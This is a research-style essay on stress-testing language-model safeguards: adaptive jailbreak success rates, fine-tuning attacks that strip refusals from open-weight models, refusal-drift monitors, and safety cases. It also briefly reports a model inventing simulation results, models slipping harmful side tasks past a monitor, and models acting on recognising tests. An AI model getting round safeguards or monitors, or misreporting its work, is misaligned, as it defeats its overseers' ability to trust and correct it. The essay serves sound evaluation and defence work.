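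The two success rates for Opus differ by a factor of about 50, partly because they have different denominators. Franco tried six templates on every request and divided the successes by all 46,956 attempts, while the adaptive rate counts each request once, however many prompts the search used. The 80 template successes came from at most 80 requests, which is 1.0% of all requests. Counted by request, adaptive search was therefore at least eight times as successful as the templates on Opus.

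Fable 5 had a lower adaptive ASR than Opus mostly because it replied to fewer attempts. Across adaptive search and a simpler persuasion attack, Fable 5 replied to 56% of attempts and Opus to 91%. Among attempts that received a reply, adaptive search succeeded 9.7% of the time on Fable 5 and 10.1% on Opus. The test used only harmful requests, so it does not measure how often Fable 5 fails to reply to harmless ones.

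### What successes and failures establish

One verified success refutes a claim that no attacker with the same access can break the model, but testers need a measured rate to refute a claim that attacks rarely work. One harmful answer in 240 requests, for example, is compatible with an attack success rate below 1%.

Failed attacks are much harder to interpret. Suppose an attack always fails on robust models and fails on 90% of vulnerable ones. A failure then raises the odds that a model is robust by a factor of only 1.1. If the attack fails on just 10% of vulnerable models, a failure raises those odds tenfold. The value of a failed attack as evidence therefore depends on how often the attack works on vulnerable models, which evaluators seldom know.

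*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a way to check whether an attack is strong enough to test an image classifier's defence. Researchers build a deliberately vulnerable version of the defence and run the original attack on it. If the attack fails there too, its failure on the real defence is little evidence of robustness.

An attack that succeeds on an undefended model may still be too weak to test a defence. In the original tests of Circuit Breakers, the embedding attack succeeded on 80.4% of requests to the unprotected Llama but only 9.6% with the defence. The attack was poorly suited to the defended model.

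The same caution applies to the activation attacks by Jiang and colleagues, which never succeeded on Llama-3-8B-RR, a model trained with Representation Rerouting. This result is consistent with the 100% ASR under embedding attacks, because the two tests changed different parts of the computation and used different search methods.

### Objections to adaptive testing

Real attackers have limited time and money, so a test with plentiful compute may make a useful defence look worthless. Nasr and colleagues reply that a defence is not secure if an attacker can break it with a day on a cluster of GPUs. Many of their attacks needed far less. In successful searches against defended versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries was between 14 and 46, depending on the defence. But these medians leave out failed searches and the compute used to run the attacking model. They also do not apply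 to Circuit Breakers, where the attack used 32 sessions of five tries per request. A developer who limits how often users can query a model needs results at several query limits.

The success rates are also not a reliable ranking of the defences. Nasr and colleagues used different test sets and attacks for different defences, and say the figures are not necessarily comparable. A standard set of attacks makes comparison fairer but can miss weaknesses specific to one model. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) reports results for 30 attacks under the same conditions. GPT-5.1 had an average attack success rate of 29.5%, but individual results ranged from 0% to 94%, and the highest figure is more relevant when an attacker can choose the method.

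Results also depend on the tester's skill. Nasr and colleagues compared people with automated search on 29 scenarios. The contestants as a group broke all 29, and the search broke 69%. Of the three contestants who tried every scenario, the best broke 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Automated attacks also depend on skill, as shown by the rise in their success rate against Circuit Breakers from 9.6% to 100%. It is therefore risky to rely only on tests by a defence's own developers. Publishing the defence and inviting outside attacks reduces the risk, but cannot guarantee that a skilled attacker has tried.

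### What a stress test should disclose

Researchers should begin a stress test by stating the claim they are testing, the attacker's access, and what the attacker knows about the defence. Knowledge of the defence can matter a lot. It raised the success rate of search attacks against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B from 76% to 95%.

Testers should also report the kinds of attack they used, whether they adapted them to the defence, the number of tries per request, and the compute or working hours used. For tests done by people, they should give the number of testers and their experience. They can disclose all this without publishing working attack prompts.

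A report should specify whether its ASR counts attempts, requests, or scenarios that anyone broke. Only 0.2% to 0.3% of contest submissions succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching, but that was enough for someone to break it. ASR also depends on how many judges must agree that an attack succeeded. Over the search and persuasion attacks, Franco's combined ASR for Opus 4.8 was 10.4% when one of five judges was enough, 5.8% when four had to agree, and 1.4% when all five had to agree.

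Finally, testers should report each attack's result as well as any average, how the same attacks perform without the defence, and how the defence affects harmless requests. If an attack failed, they should explain why they think it was strong enough to have found a weakness.

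## Stress tests that change the model's weights

Nasr and colleagues broke most of the twelve defences without altering any model's weights. An attacker who can retrain the model is even harder to stop. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models against nine kinds of tampering. For every model, including the five with extra training meant to make their safety more robust, at least one attack produced detailed harmful answers and left most of the model's general ability intact.

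### Who can alter a model

Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove the filters around it, retrain it and share the result. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers cannot undo the release of a model's weights. OpenAI withdrew a faulty update of GPT-4o in April 2025, but it could not have recalled every copy of gpt-oss-120b, whose weights are public. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) reports that Hugging Face hosts about 7,000 models that people have fine-tuned to remove safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute notes that auditors cannot assess the risks from such modifications by testing a model's inputs and outputs.

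Fine-tuning services pose a narrower version of the same risk. The customer supplies the training data, but the company keeps the weights and can screen the data and monitor the model's answers. Even so, Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers weakened a model's safety through such a service.

Tampering can be accidental, as when harmless fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals, or malicious, as when someone sets out to remove them. A model can be vulnerable to both, but only an attacker will look for the training settings that do the most damage.

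### The worst of forty settings

Six of the nine attacks in TamperBench fine-tune the model on harmful examples. Three of these six are forms of jailbreak-tuning, which trains the model to comply when a request comes with a particular jailbreak. Two more attacks fine-tune on harmless passages from books, to imitate accidental tampering. The last does not change the weights and uses the embedding attack that Schwinn and Geisler ran against Circuit Breakers.

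The harm score is again StrongREJECT, which depends on whether the model refuses and how specific and convincing its answer is. For each model and each fine-tuning attack, the researchers ran 40 trials with different settings, such as the learning rate and the number of training steps. A search program used the results of earlier trials to choose the next settings.

The search can greatly change the estimate. Suppose 36 of the 40 settings give a harm score of 0.2 and the other four give 0.8. A tester who picks one setting at random has a 90% chance of measuring 0.2 and concluding that the model is fairly safe. An attacker who tries all 40 can keep the most harmful model, so 0.8 is the better estimate of the risk.

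Picking the highest score also tends to overstate the result, because it favors settings that scored well partly by luck. If all forty settings had a true score of 0.70 and measurement errors had a standard deviation of 0.03, the highest measured score would be about 0.76 on average. Retesting the highest-scoring model on new requests would remove this bias. The bias is too small to explain a jump from near zero to above 0.7, but it matters when two models differ by only a few hundredths.

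A search can also miss stronger attacks. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, TamperBench increased the number of harmful training examples from 64 to 3,000, and the best scores rose from about 0.63 to 0.70. It did not search settings for the embedding attack, because each run took seven to eight times as much computation as a fine-tuning attack.

For accidental tampering, the average result over reasonable settings would be a better guide to what usually happens than the worst result from forty settings. A developer adapting a model to a product has no reason to choose the settings that make it most harmful.

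### Why lost ability has to be limited

A badly damaged model can score high on harm without being much use to someone who wants to do harm. StrongREJECT rewards specific and convincing answers, but such answers can still be wrong. When TamperBench chose settings only by harm score, harmful fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, from 59% to 18%. Guessing would give about 10%, since each question has ten possible answers.

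The main results therefore count only trials that meet the condition

accuracy after tampering ≥ 0.9 × accuracy before tampering

A model that starts at 40% accuracy must keep at least 36%. The researchers measured accuracy on 560 questions, so the standard error at that level is about two percentage points, and some models near the limit were probably wrongly accepted or rejected. They also applied the limit only after the search finished. A search that accounted for lost ability from the start might have found more harmful models that still qualified.

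MMLU-Pro is a reasonable stand-in for general ability. Tampering reduced MMLU-Pro scores by at least 10% in 28 cases. Scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and coding each fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of those cases. But changes in MMLU-Pro scores did not correlate with changes in scores on LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills. Evaluators should therefore measure the relevant skills directly when a model might help someone make a biological weapon.

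### No model kept its safety

With the 10% limit in place, the worst attack gave a harm score above 0.74 on all 21 models. Jailbreak-tuning was usually the most damaging attack. In an earlier version of the study, it still tended to do the most damage when a small share of harmful examples was hidden among harmless ones. This matters for fine-tuning services, where an attacker has to get the training data past the company's checks.

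A high score after tampering does not always mean that the tampering made the model much less safe. In the earlier version, Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.65 before tampering and 0.89 after.

The researchers also compared base models with versions that had gone through post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and often includes safety fine-tuning. The effects went in opposite directions in the two families. These scores are from the earlier version:

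| Model | Average over malicious attacks | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, base | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3-8B, post-trained | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-8B, post-trained | 0.74 | 0.87 |

After tampering, both Llama versions refused about equally often, so the results don't show that post-training made Llama's refusals easier to remove. The post-trained version scored higher because it gave better answers to harmful requests. The post-trained Qwen3 models refused more often than their base versions and gave poorer answers. The differences are modest, and the TamperBench team are unsure whether those between the 8-billion-parameter models are statistically significant.

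Model size has a similar effect on the harm score. Under malicious attacks, Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 and Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 0.84, although their refusal rates were similar, at 12% and 10%. The small model looks safer mainly because its harmful answers are lower in quality. Evaluators testing whether safety training survived should therefore report the refusal rate alongside the harm score.

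### Five defended versions of Llama 3

The five defended models all started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. TamperBench used the weights that each defence's developers had released, which avoids the risk of testing a faulty reproduction. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model still refused, averaged over the malicious attacks.

| Defence | What the training does | Refusals after tampering |
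|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10% |
| ReFAT | Simulates ablation of the refusal direction | about 9–13% |
| Representation Rerouting | Disrupts the internal states behind harmful answers | about 9–13% |
| CRL | Groups the activations for harmful prompts together | about 9–13% |
| LAT | Disturbs activations during training | about 9–13% |
| TAR | Simulates fine-tuning attacks | 38% |

The four defences that train a model's internal representations left it refusing about as often as the undefended model. Such defences can still help against other attacks. TamperBench's own CRL-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reduced the success rate of GCG from 15% to 5%. CRL was designed for attacks on the prompt and its embeddings, whereas fine-tuning can change the weights that produce the protected activations. Evidence that a model's activations resist disturbance at release is therefore weak evidence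 about the model after someone retrains it.

CRL also shows why average and worst-case scores should be reported separately. In the earlier version of the study, CRL lowered the average harm score over malicious attacks from 0.77 to 0.52, but the worst-case score only from 0.88 to 0.87. An attacker who tried a single kind of attack would often have got a much less harmful model, but trying them all would have produced one almost as harmful as without CRL. The average roughly indicates how much an attacker has to search, so lowering it usefully protects a fine-tuning service that can detect repeated attempts. The worst case matters more for public weights, because one successful attacker can share the altered model with everyone else.

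TAR is the only one of the five that trains against simulated fine-tuning, and it was the only one that clearly preserved refusals. In the earlier version, its worst-case score was 0.21 below the undefended model's. After the researchers strengthened the attacks with more harmful data, among other changes, TAR's worst-case score was above 0.74, like all the others.

TAR also made the model much less capable. Before any tampering, the TAR model scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, while the other defended models scored at least 40%. Part of the gap is due to formatting, because the model left out the required answer letter in 22% of its responses. But when a language model graded the answers instead, the score rose only to 24%. The limit on lost ability does not correct for this damage, since it compares each tampered model with the same model before tampering. The damage may partly explain why the TAR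 model's harmful answers scored lower.

### Measuring harm during the attack

TamperBench reports one score for each attack. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, instead tested eleven models every 100 steps during attacks of 500 steps. Their attacks aimed to recover dangerous biology knowledge, so the results are about knowledge and not refusal. Safety is the share of questions on hazardous biology that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. They combine the two in the tamper resistance score:

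TRS = safety × capability

The tamper resistance integral (TRI) is the area under the curve of this score over the attack. The published values are all below 1, so they appear to be averages (the area divided by the number of steps).

Suppose two models each have a constant capability of 0.6, and fine-tuning lowers their safety from 0.7 to 0.3, at step 400 in the first model and step 50 in the second. Both end with a TRS of 0.18, so a test at the end would rate them equally, but the first averages 0.37 over the attack and the second 0.20. The curve shows how much training the attacker needed, and whether harm rose while the model was still useful or only after its general ability had collapsed.

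The interval between tests has to suit the speed of the attack. Testing every 100 steps would not distinguish a model that failed at step 5 from one that failed at step 95. The dissociated models built by Jiang and colleagues exceeded 80% harmful compliance within five steps.

Reducing the curve to a single number can also lose information. For example, safety of 0.9 with capability of 0.4 gives the same TRS as 0.6 for both. TRI does not subtract the starting level, so a model that never knew much about hazardous biology can score well without resisting anything.

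The results for three defended versions of Llama 3 8B illustrate these problems. LAT had a TRI of 0.321, Representation Rerouting 0.297 and TAR 0.145, compared with 0.316 for an undefended model. LAT's lead of 0.005 means little because the undefended model was the newer Llama 3.1, and changing the attack's batch size moved that model's TRI by 0.022. Each test also had only 100 questions, so chance may explain some of the temporary recoveries that Dahlgren and Muhamed report during attacks.

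TAR's average safety of 0.917 means that the model answered only about 8% of the biology questions correctly, while guessing among the four options would give 25%. Its average capability of 0.144 was also below what guessing would give on most such tests. The most likely explanation is that the model often failed to give a usable answer, as it did in TamperBench. Dahlgren and Muhamed likewise conclude that TAR achieved safety but broke the model.

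### From thousands of steps to hundreds

Curves are also the best way to check how long a defence lasts. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) applied six defences to four chat models, then fine-tuned the defended models on 9,000 harmful examples at three learning rates. They measured harm and capability at 21 checkpoints over three passes through the data. They did not adapt the attack to any defence, so any loss of protection came only from more training.

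All 72 defended runs ended with a higher StrongREJECT harm score than the model had at release, with an average increase of 0.372. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest learning rate, all six defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended model's score. A developer who stopped the test early could have mistaken a delay in the rise of harm for lasting protection. However, a defence called VAA kept harm low on Zephyr-7B throughout, and in several other runs harm rose only as general ability fell.

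Zloczower and colleagues trace the weakness to how such defences work. Developers train the model to withstand a limited attack, such as a small change to the weights or a few simulated steps of harmful training. They must settle on the defence before release, and an attacker can then train for long enough to take the model beyond anything they prepared it for.

This helps explain why later estimates of tamper resistance are lower than early claims. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced TAR, reported safeguards that survived thousands of steps of fine-tuning. Other developers have claimed tens of thousands. According to a review by Casper and colleagues that TamperBench cites, outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at most. In November 2025, Casper put the figure lower, at a few dozen steps or perhaps a couple of hundred. Results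 also depend on details of the test other than its length. Zloczower and colleagues describe earlier work in which changing the random seed, the training software or the data overturned conclusions about TAR and another defence, RepNoise.

The number of fine-tuning steps means little without the other training settings. A thousand steps cover 8,000 examples at a batch size of 8 and 64,000 at a batch size of 64, and a higher learning rate changes the model more at each step. Evaluators should report the amount of data, the learning rate and the compute used along with the step count.

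Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at best make tampering impractical. But attackers can choose the easiest method, which may not be fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tried simpler, well-known attacks on models with safeguards against harmful fine-tuning. Without any fine-tuning, these attacks raised success rates from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

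## Reporting the two kinds of result separately

Monitoring a fine-tuning run and attacking a few of its checkpoints produces several kinds of evidence, and developers can easily report one kind as if it were another. For example, a flat drift curve can look like proof that the model stayed robust. Developers can avoid this by reporting each kind of evidence separately, along with where they collected it and what claim it supports.

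### One row for each kind of evidence

A test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. It recommends defining precisely what a test should measure and, if that has several parts, measuring each separately.

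A model with robust refusal should at least refuse harmful requests under attack and still answer harmless ones. Drift might predict these behaviors, but it doesn't measure them directly, so a developer who offers low drift as evidence of robustness has to show that it predicts them.

The table sorts the evidence from the R2D2 run by Lan and colleagues in this way.

| Evidence | What they measured | Where and how often | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
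|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed geometry | Position, length and rotation of refusal directions; effective rank | Light measurements throughout; full set at 5 checkpoints | These measurements changed, or stayed steady, at these steps | The model resists attacks |
| Ablation | Behaviour after removing a direction or subspace | Steps 50, 250 and 500 | Removing it changes behaviour at that step | It is the whole refusal mechanism, or the model has a backup |
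| Fixed-source attack | ASR of old GCG attacks | Throughout | Resistance to these prompts rose or fell | New attacks would do no better |
| Adaptive attack | ASR of new GCG and AutoDAN attacks on 400 requests | Steps 50, 250 and 500 | These attacks succeed this often at that step | Other steps or other attacks would give the same result |
| Over-refusal and usefulness | Refusals of 250 safe prompts; grades for 60 answers | Refusals throughout; grades at 4 checkpoints | A low ASR did or did not come with refusals of harmless requests | The model is generally capable |

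Ablation has its own row because it changes the activations, while the geometry measurements leave them unchanged. The results in the two rows can conflict, as they did for the models Jiang and colleagues built.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. A developer saves 100 checkpoints during a fine-tuning run. At every checkpoint, the refusal direction has a cosine similarity of 0.97 to 0.99 with the original direction, so it has barely drifted. The developer generates new GCG attacks on 400 harmful requests at each of three checkpoints.

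| Checkpoint | Successes | ASR | 95% confidence limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 of 400 | 0% | at most 0.75% (one-sided) |
| 50 | 12 of 400 | 3% | 1.7% to 5.2% |
| 100 | 160 of 400 | 40% | 35% to 45% |

Zero successes do not prove that the true rate is zero. If each attack succeeds with probability p, then 400 independent attacks all fail with probability (1 − p)^400. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/400) = 0.0075

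If the true rate were above 0.75%, there would have been less than a 5% chance of getting zero. Dividing 3 by the number of attacks gives nearly the same threshold.

For the other two checkpoints, the Wilson interval works well. If p is now the measured rate, n the number of requests and z = 1.96, the limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The simpler formula p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n) gives 1.3% to 4.7% for the 12 successes. With no successes, it gives an interval of zero width, which would wrongly suggest that the result is certain.

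A faulty summary of this run might be:

> Refusal geometry was stable at all 100 checkpoints, and adaptive attacks confirmed that the model was robust for most of training, with an average ASR of 14%.

Nobody attacked most of training, so the attacks could not confirm anything about it. The 14% is the average of three very different checkpoints and describes none of them. A sound summary would be:

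> Drift was flat at all 100 checkpoints, but attack success rose across the three checkpoints we attacked. New GCG attacks on 400 harmful requests succeeded 0 times at checkpoint 10 (95% upper bound 0.75%), 12 times at checkpoint 50 (95% interval 1.7% to 5.2%) and 160 times at checkpoint 100 (95% interval 35% to 45%). We did not attack the other 97 checkpoints.

ASR rose to about 40% while drift stayed flat, so in this run the monitor failed to detect a large loss of robustness. The developer should also report over-refusal at the same three checkpoints, in case checkpoint 10 refused everything, as the early R2D2 checkpoints did.

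By the same calculation, the rise in adaptive GCG's success during the R2D2 run is much larger than sampling error. The attack succeeded on 166 of 400 requests at step 250 (37% to 46%) and 245 of 400 at step 500 (56% to 66%). The increase in the usefulness audit is less certain. Clearly helpful answers rose from 9 of 60 (8% to 26%) to 15 of 60 (16% to 37%), and these intervals overlap. Comparing the two checkpoints prompt by prompt might settle whether the model really became more helpful.

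### What a confidence interval leaves out

These intervals account only for random variation in which requests were sampled for the test. Chouldechova and colleagues are more concerned about systematic errors, which a larger sample would not remove.

A judge's mistakes are one such error. If testers know the judge's TPR and FPR, they can rearrange the formula for the measured ASR to estimate the true rate:

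true ASR ≈ (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose the judge in the invented example recognises 90% of successes and counts 2% of failures as successes. Correcting for these errors lowers the 3% at checkpoint 50 to about 1.1%, with an interval of 0% to 3.6% before allowing for uncertainty about the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each system. Checkpoints from one run can also differ enough to need separate error rates, since an early model might write only short refusals and a later one long, confused answers.

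Related requests also make an interval too narrow. If the 400 requests were 40 groups of ten, and the requests in each group always succeeded or failed together, the test would contain only 40 independent results. Zero successes would then give an upper bound of 7.2%, almost ten times the original figure.

The number of tries must also be the same at every checkpoint. Suppose two checkpoints have a single-try ASR of 20%. At one, a fifth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, while at the other, every request succeeds a fifth of the time. With 49 tries per request, the first ASR stays at 20% and the second reaches nearly 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw something similar when they varied the sampling settings of Llama 2. Single-try ASR stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures (settings that make the output more random), while ASR over 49 tries rose with temperature.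 Testers should therefore keep the sampling settings fixed too.

An interval from one training run cannot measure how much the results would vary with another random seed. The 0.75% bound applies only to this attack, this set of requests and this checkpoint.

### Common errors

The most common mistake is to treat flat drift on the monitor as a test of the checkpoints that nobody attacked. Suppose a developer attacks three of 100 checkpoints, chosen at random, and finds all three secure. If 62 of the 100 were vulnerable, this would still happen about 5% of the time, so the three results can't rule out that most of the run was vulnerable. Flat drift would be evidence that the other 97 are secure only if earlier, similar runs had shown that ASR stays low when drift stays flat.

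Plotting fixed-source and adaptive results as one curve can show a change that never happened. In the R2D2 run, replayed GCG attacks had an ASR of 3.5% at step 250, and new ones had an ASR of 61.3% at step 500. A line between these two points rises by 58 percentage points. Measured separately, the ASR rose by about 20 points for new attacks and 22 for replayed ones. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this kind of mistake to judging a medical treatment by comparing two-year survival in one group with three-year survival in another.

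They found a similar mismatch in a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B. One had an attack success rate (ASR) of 89% and the other 31%, but the 89% came from the best of 392 answers to each request and the 31% from a single answer, so the two numbers don't show which attack is better. In a chart of a fine-tuning run, adaptive results should appear as separate points with error bars, because a line between them would suggest that the ASR had been measured between those points.

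Combining geometry and ASR into a single "robustness score" is also a bad idea. Suppose a developer averages the cosine with the original refusal direction and the share of attacks that fail. A checkpoint with a cosine of 0.98 and an ASR of 40% scores 0.79, the same as one with a cosine of 0.60 and an ASR of 2%, even though the second is far harder to attack.

Combining measures can help when no single one is adequate, as Bean and colleagues accept, but they should all measure the same thing. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out two checks for this. Scores that measure the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and the pattern of correlations should separate that ability from others (discriminant validity). Refusal drift and ASR failed the first check in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, where two models with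 almost the same drift had very different ASRs.

A correlation between drift and ASR over three checkpoints can also look convincing but be meaningless. Three values can fall in six orders, so even an unrelated measurement has a one-in-six chance of ranking the checkpoints exactly as predicted. If either a rising or a falling pattern would count as a success, the chance is one in three. Ranks also ignore the size of the differences. Drifts of 0.011, 0.012 and 0.013 would perfectly match the ranking of the ASRs in the invented example, although the drift is practically flat.

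Choosing the layer after seeing the ASR makes this much worse. In a model with 32 layers, about five would give perfect agreement by chance, and the developer could present any of them as the layer that matters for safety. The developer should choose the layer, or a rule for finding it, before running the attacks. Lan and colleagues did this reasonably well, using the same scoring rule at every checkpoint of a run, and the rule did not use ASR. A developer can also search for the best layer on one run and test the choice on another.

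With five checkpoints, the probability of perfect agreement by chance falls to 1 in 120, but such agreement is still weaker evidence than it seems. Many things change steadily during training, so they will correlate whether or not they are connected. In the R2D2 run, the step number alone would have ranked the three adaptive GCG results perfectly. Comparing many separate runs is better, as Cao and colleagues did with 138 fine-tuned models.

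### Where to place the attacks

Before training starts, the developer should choose some checkpoints to attack regardless of what the monitor finds. These should include the checkpoint intended for release, because that is the model people will use. The others can be spread over the run, preferably with some randomness. In the R2D2 run, the adaptive attacks were run at steps 50, 250 and 500, and the training method replaced part of its attack pool every 50 steps, so all three tests came at the same point in that cycle. This probably made little difference, but picking a random step within each part of the run would have removed the doubt.

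The monitor can then trigger extra attacks, for instance when drift passes a threshold the developer set in advance. In the R2D2 run, a sudden fall in over-refusal or a rise in the success of replayed attacks would have been just as good a trigger.

The developer should report scheduled and triggered tests separately, because the monitor selects checkpoints that look suspicious, and pooling the results can overstate the run's average ASR. Suppose 90 checkpoints have a true ASR of 5% and ten have 40%, for an average of 8.5%. If the monitor flags eight of the ten vulnerable checkpoints and two others, the flagged checkpoints average 33%. Pooling them with five scheduled tests that average 8.5% gives about 25%, nearly three times the run's true average.

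Scheduled tests can also reveal failures that the monitor missed, whereas triggered tests can reveal only its false alarms.

A developer with a fixed budget can attack more checkpoints by using fewer requests at each. The 1,200 attacks in the invented example would be enough for 100 requests at each of 12 checkpoints. Zero successes at a checkpoint would then give an upper bound of 3.0% instead of 0.75%, and an ASR of 40% would have an interval of 31% to 50%. This is precise enough to detect a rise from 3% to 40%, and testing 12 checkpoints instead of three would show much more precisely when the rise happened. The release checkpoint should still get the full 400 requests, because the exact rate matters more there.

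The developer could also finish the scheduled tests and then search for the rise. In the example, it lies somewhere between checkpoints 50 and 100. The developer could attack checkpoint 75, then the checkpoint halfway through whichever part contains the rise, and so on. At most six tests would narrow the rise down to two neighbouring checkpoints, provided that ASR rises once and stays high. The developer would choose these checkpoints because of earlier results, so the tests belong with the triggered ones.

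### Writing the argument as a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It can prevent some of these errors because the developer has to write down each step from the evidence to the conclusion.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has this form. Its main analysis of the risk from misaligned models contains eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Some of these rest on narrower claims that have their own evidence. A separate list of limitations includes the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The report covers broader risks than refusal, but the same layout would suit a report on a fine-tuning run.

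In the invented example, suppose the developer wants to release checkpoint 40 because drift was flat and the attacks at checkpoints 10 and 50 rarely succeeded. The argument might be:

1. New GCG attacks rarely succeeded at checkpoints 10 and 50.
2. Drift was flat between them.
3. When drift is flat, ASR does not change much.
4. Therefore ASR is low at checkpoint 40.

The first two claims have good evidence. The third has none, and the same run contradicts it, because ASR rose from 3% to 40% while drift was flat between checkpoints 50 and 100. A normal summary would probably leave this claim unstated. Writing it down lets the developer see that the best solution is to attack checkpoint 40.

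Even then, the safety case would also need to establish that the attack was strong enough to find a weakness and that the model still answers harmless requests. The report could still describe the steady geometry seen during the run, but the conclusion would no longer depend on it.

### Internal evidence in Anthropic's system cards

Developers publish system cards to describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, largely separates internal evidence from attack results. It covers attempts to get past the cybersecurity safeguards in one chapter, prompt-injection tests in another, and evidence from activations in the alignment chapter, as part of the discussion of how reliable the alignment assessment is. It also reports results for harmful and harmless requests separately.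 The model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, but rarely refused harmless ones.

For the internal analysis, Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns an activation into a description in ordinary words. An investigator based on Claude searched these descriptions for places where the model's internal state differed from what it wrote. In one example, the model's output included results from a simulation it had never run, and the descriptions suggested that its internal state represented the results as made up. Anthropic groups such findings into ten patterns and concludes that none indicates a significant misalignment concern.

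Anthropic discloses two limits on this evidence. All the activations came from an early snapshot of the model, while most other tests in the card used the final one. The investigator also looked only at transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged as concerning. The findings therefore show that these internal states can occur, but not how common they are or whether they remained in the released model. Anthropic gives no rates for the ten patterns, which is sensible given how it chose the transcripts. It also reports no test in that section of whether changing the activations would change the behaviour, so the evidence belongs in the observation row of the table, not with the ablations.

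The behavioural results are easier to interpret. Most scores in the main automated audit are averages over about 4,100 investigations, with 95% confidence intervals. In another test, models tried to complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. Anthropic searched for the prompts that most helped models succeed and reported each model's highest-scoring run. Mythos 5.1 succeeded about 25% of the time when the monitor could not see its reasoning, and 16% to 17% when it could. Reporting the best prompt is right for an adaptive test, but the highest of several results tends to slightly overstate the true success rate, and the intervals do not seem to account for that.

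Readers also have to check which version a result describes, and Anthropic states this for each test. Fable 5.1 has extra classifiers that can block a request or pass it to another model. If an attack on Fable 5.1 fails, the classifiers may have stopped it, so the failure doesn't confirm that the model's own activations are safe.

The later card for Mythos 5.2 gives a rate for one internal finding. A judge scored audit transcripts from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness, meaning that the model treats its situation as a test. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence links this belief to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts and 35% of Mythos 5.1 transcripts scored at least 6. It criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of how,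 or how much, this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

The criticism is fair because the score combines an internal state with a judgement about its effect. A higher score could mean that the model recognises more tests or that recognising them affects more of its choices. Recognising a test could also make the model behave better or worse. To find out, Anthropic could suppress the internal representation of being tested and run the same scenarios again. Anthropic included such experiments in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a separate section from the probes for evaluation awareness.
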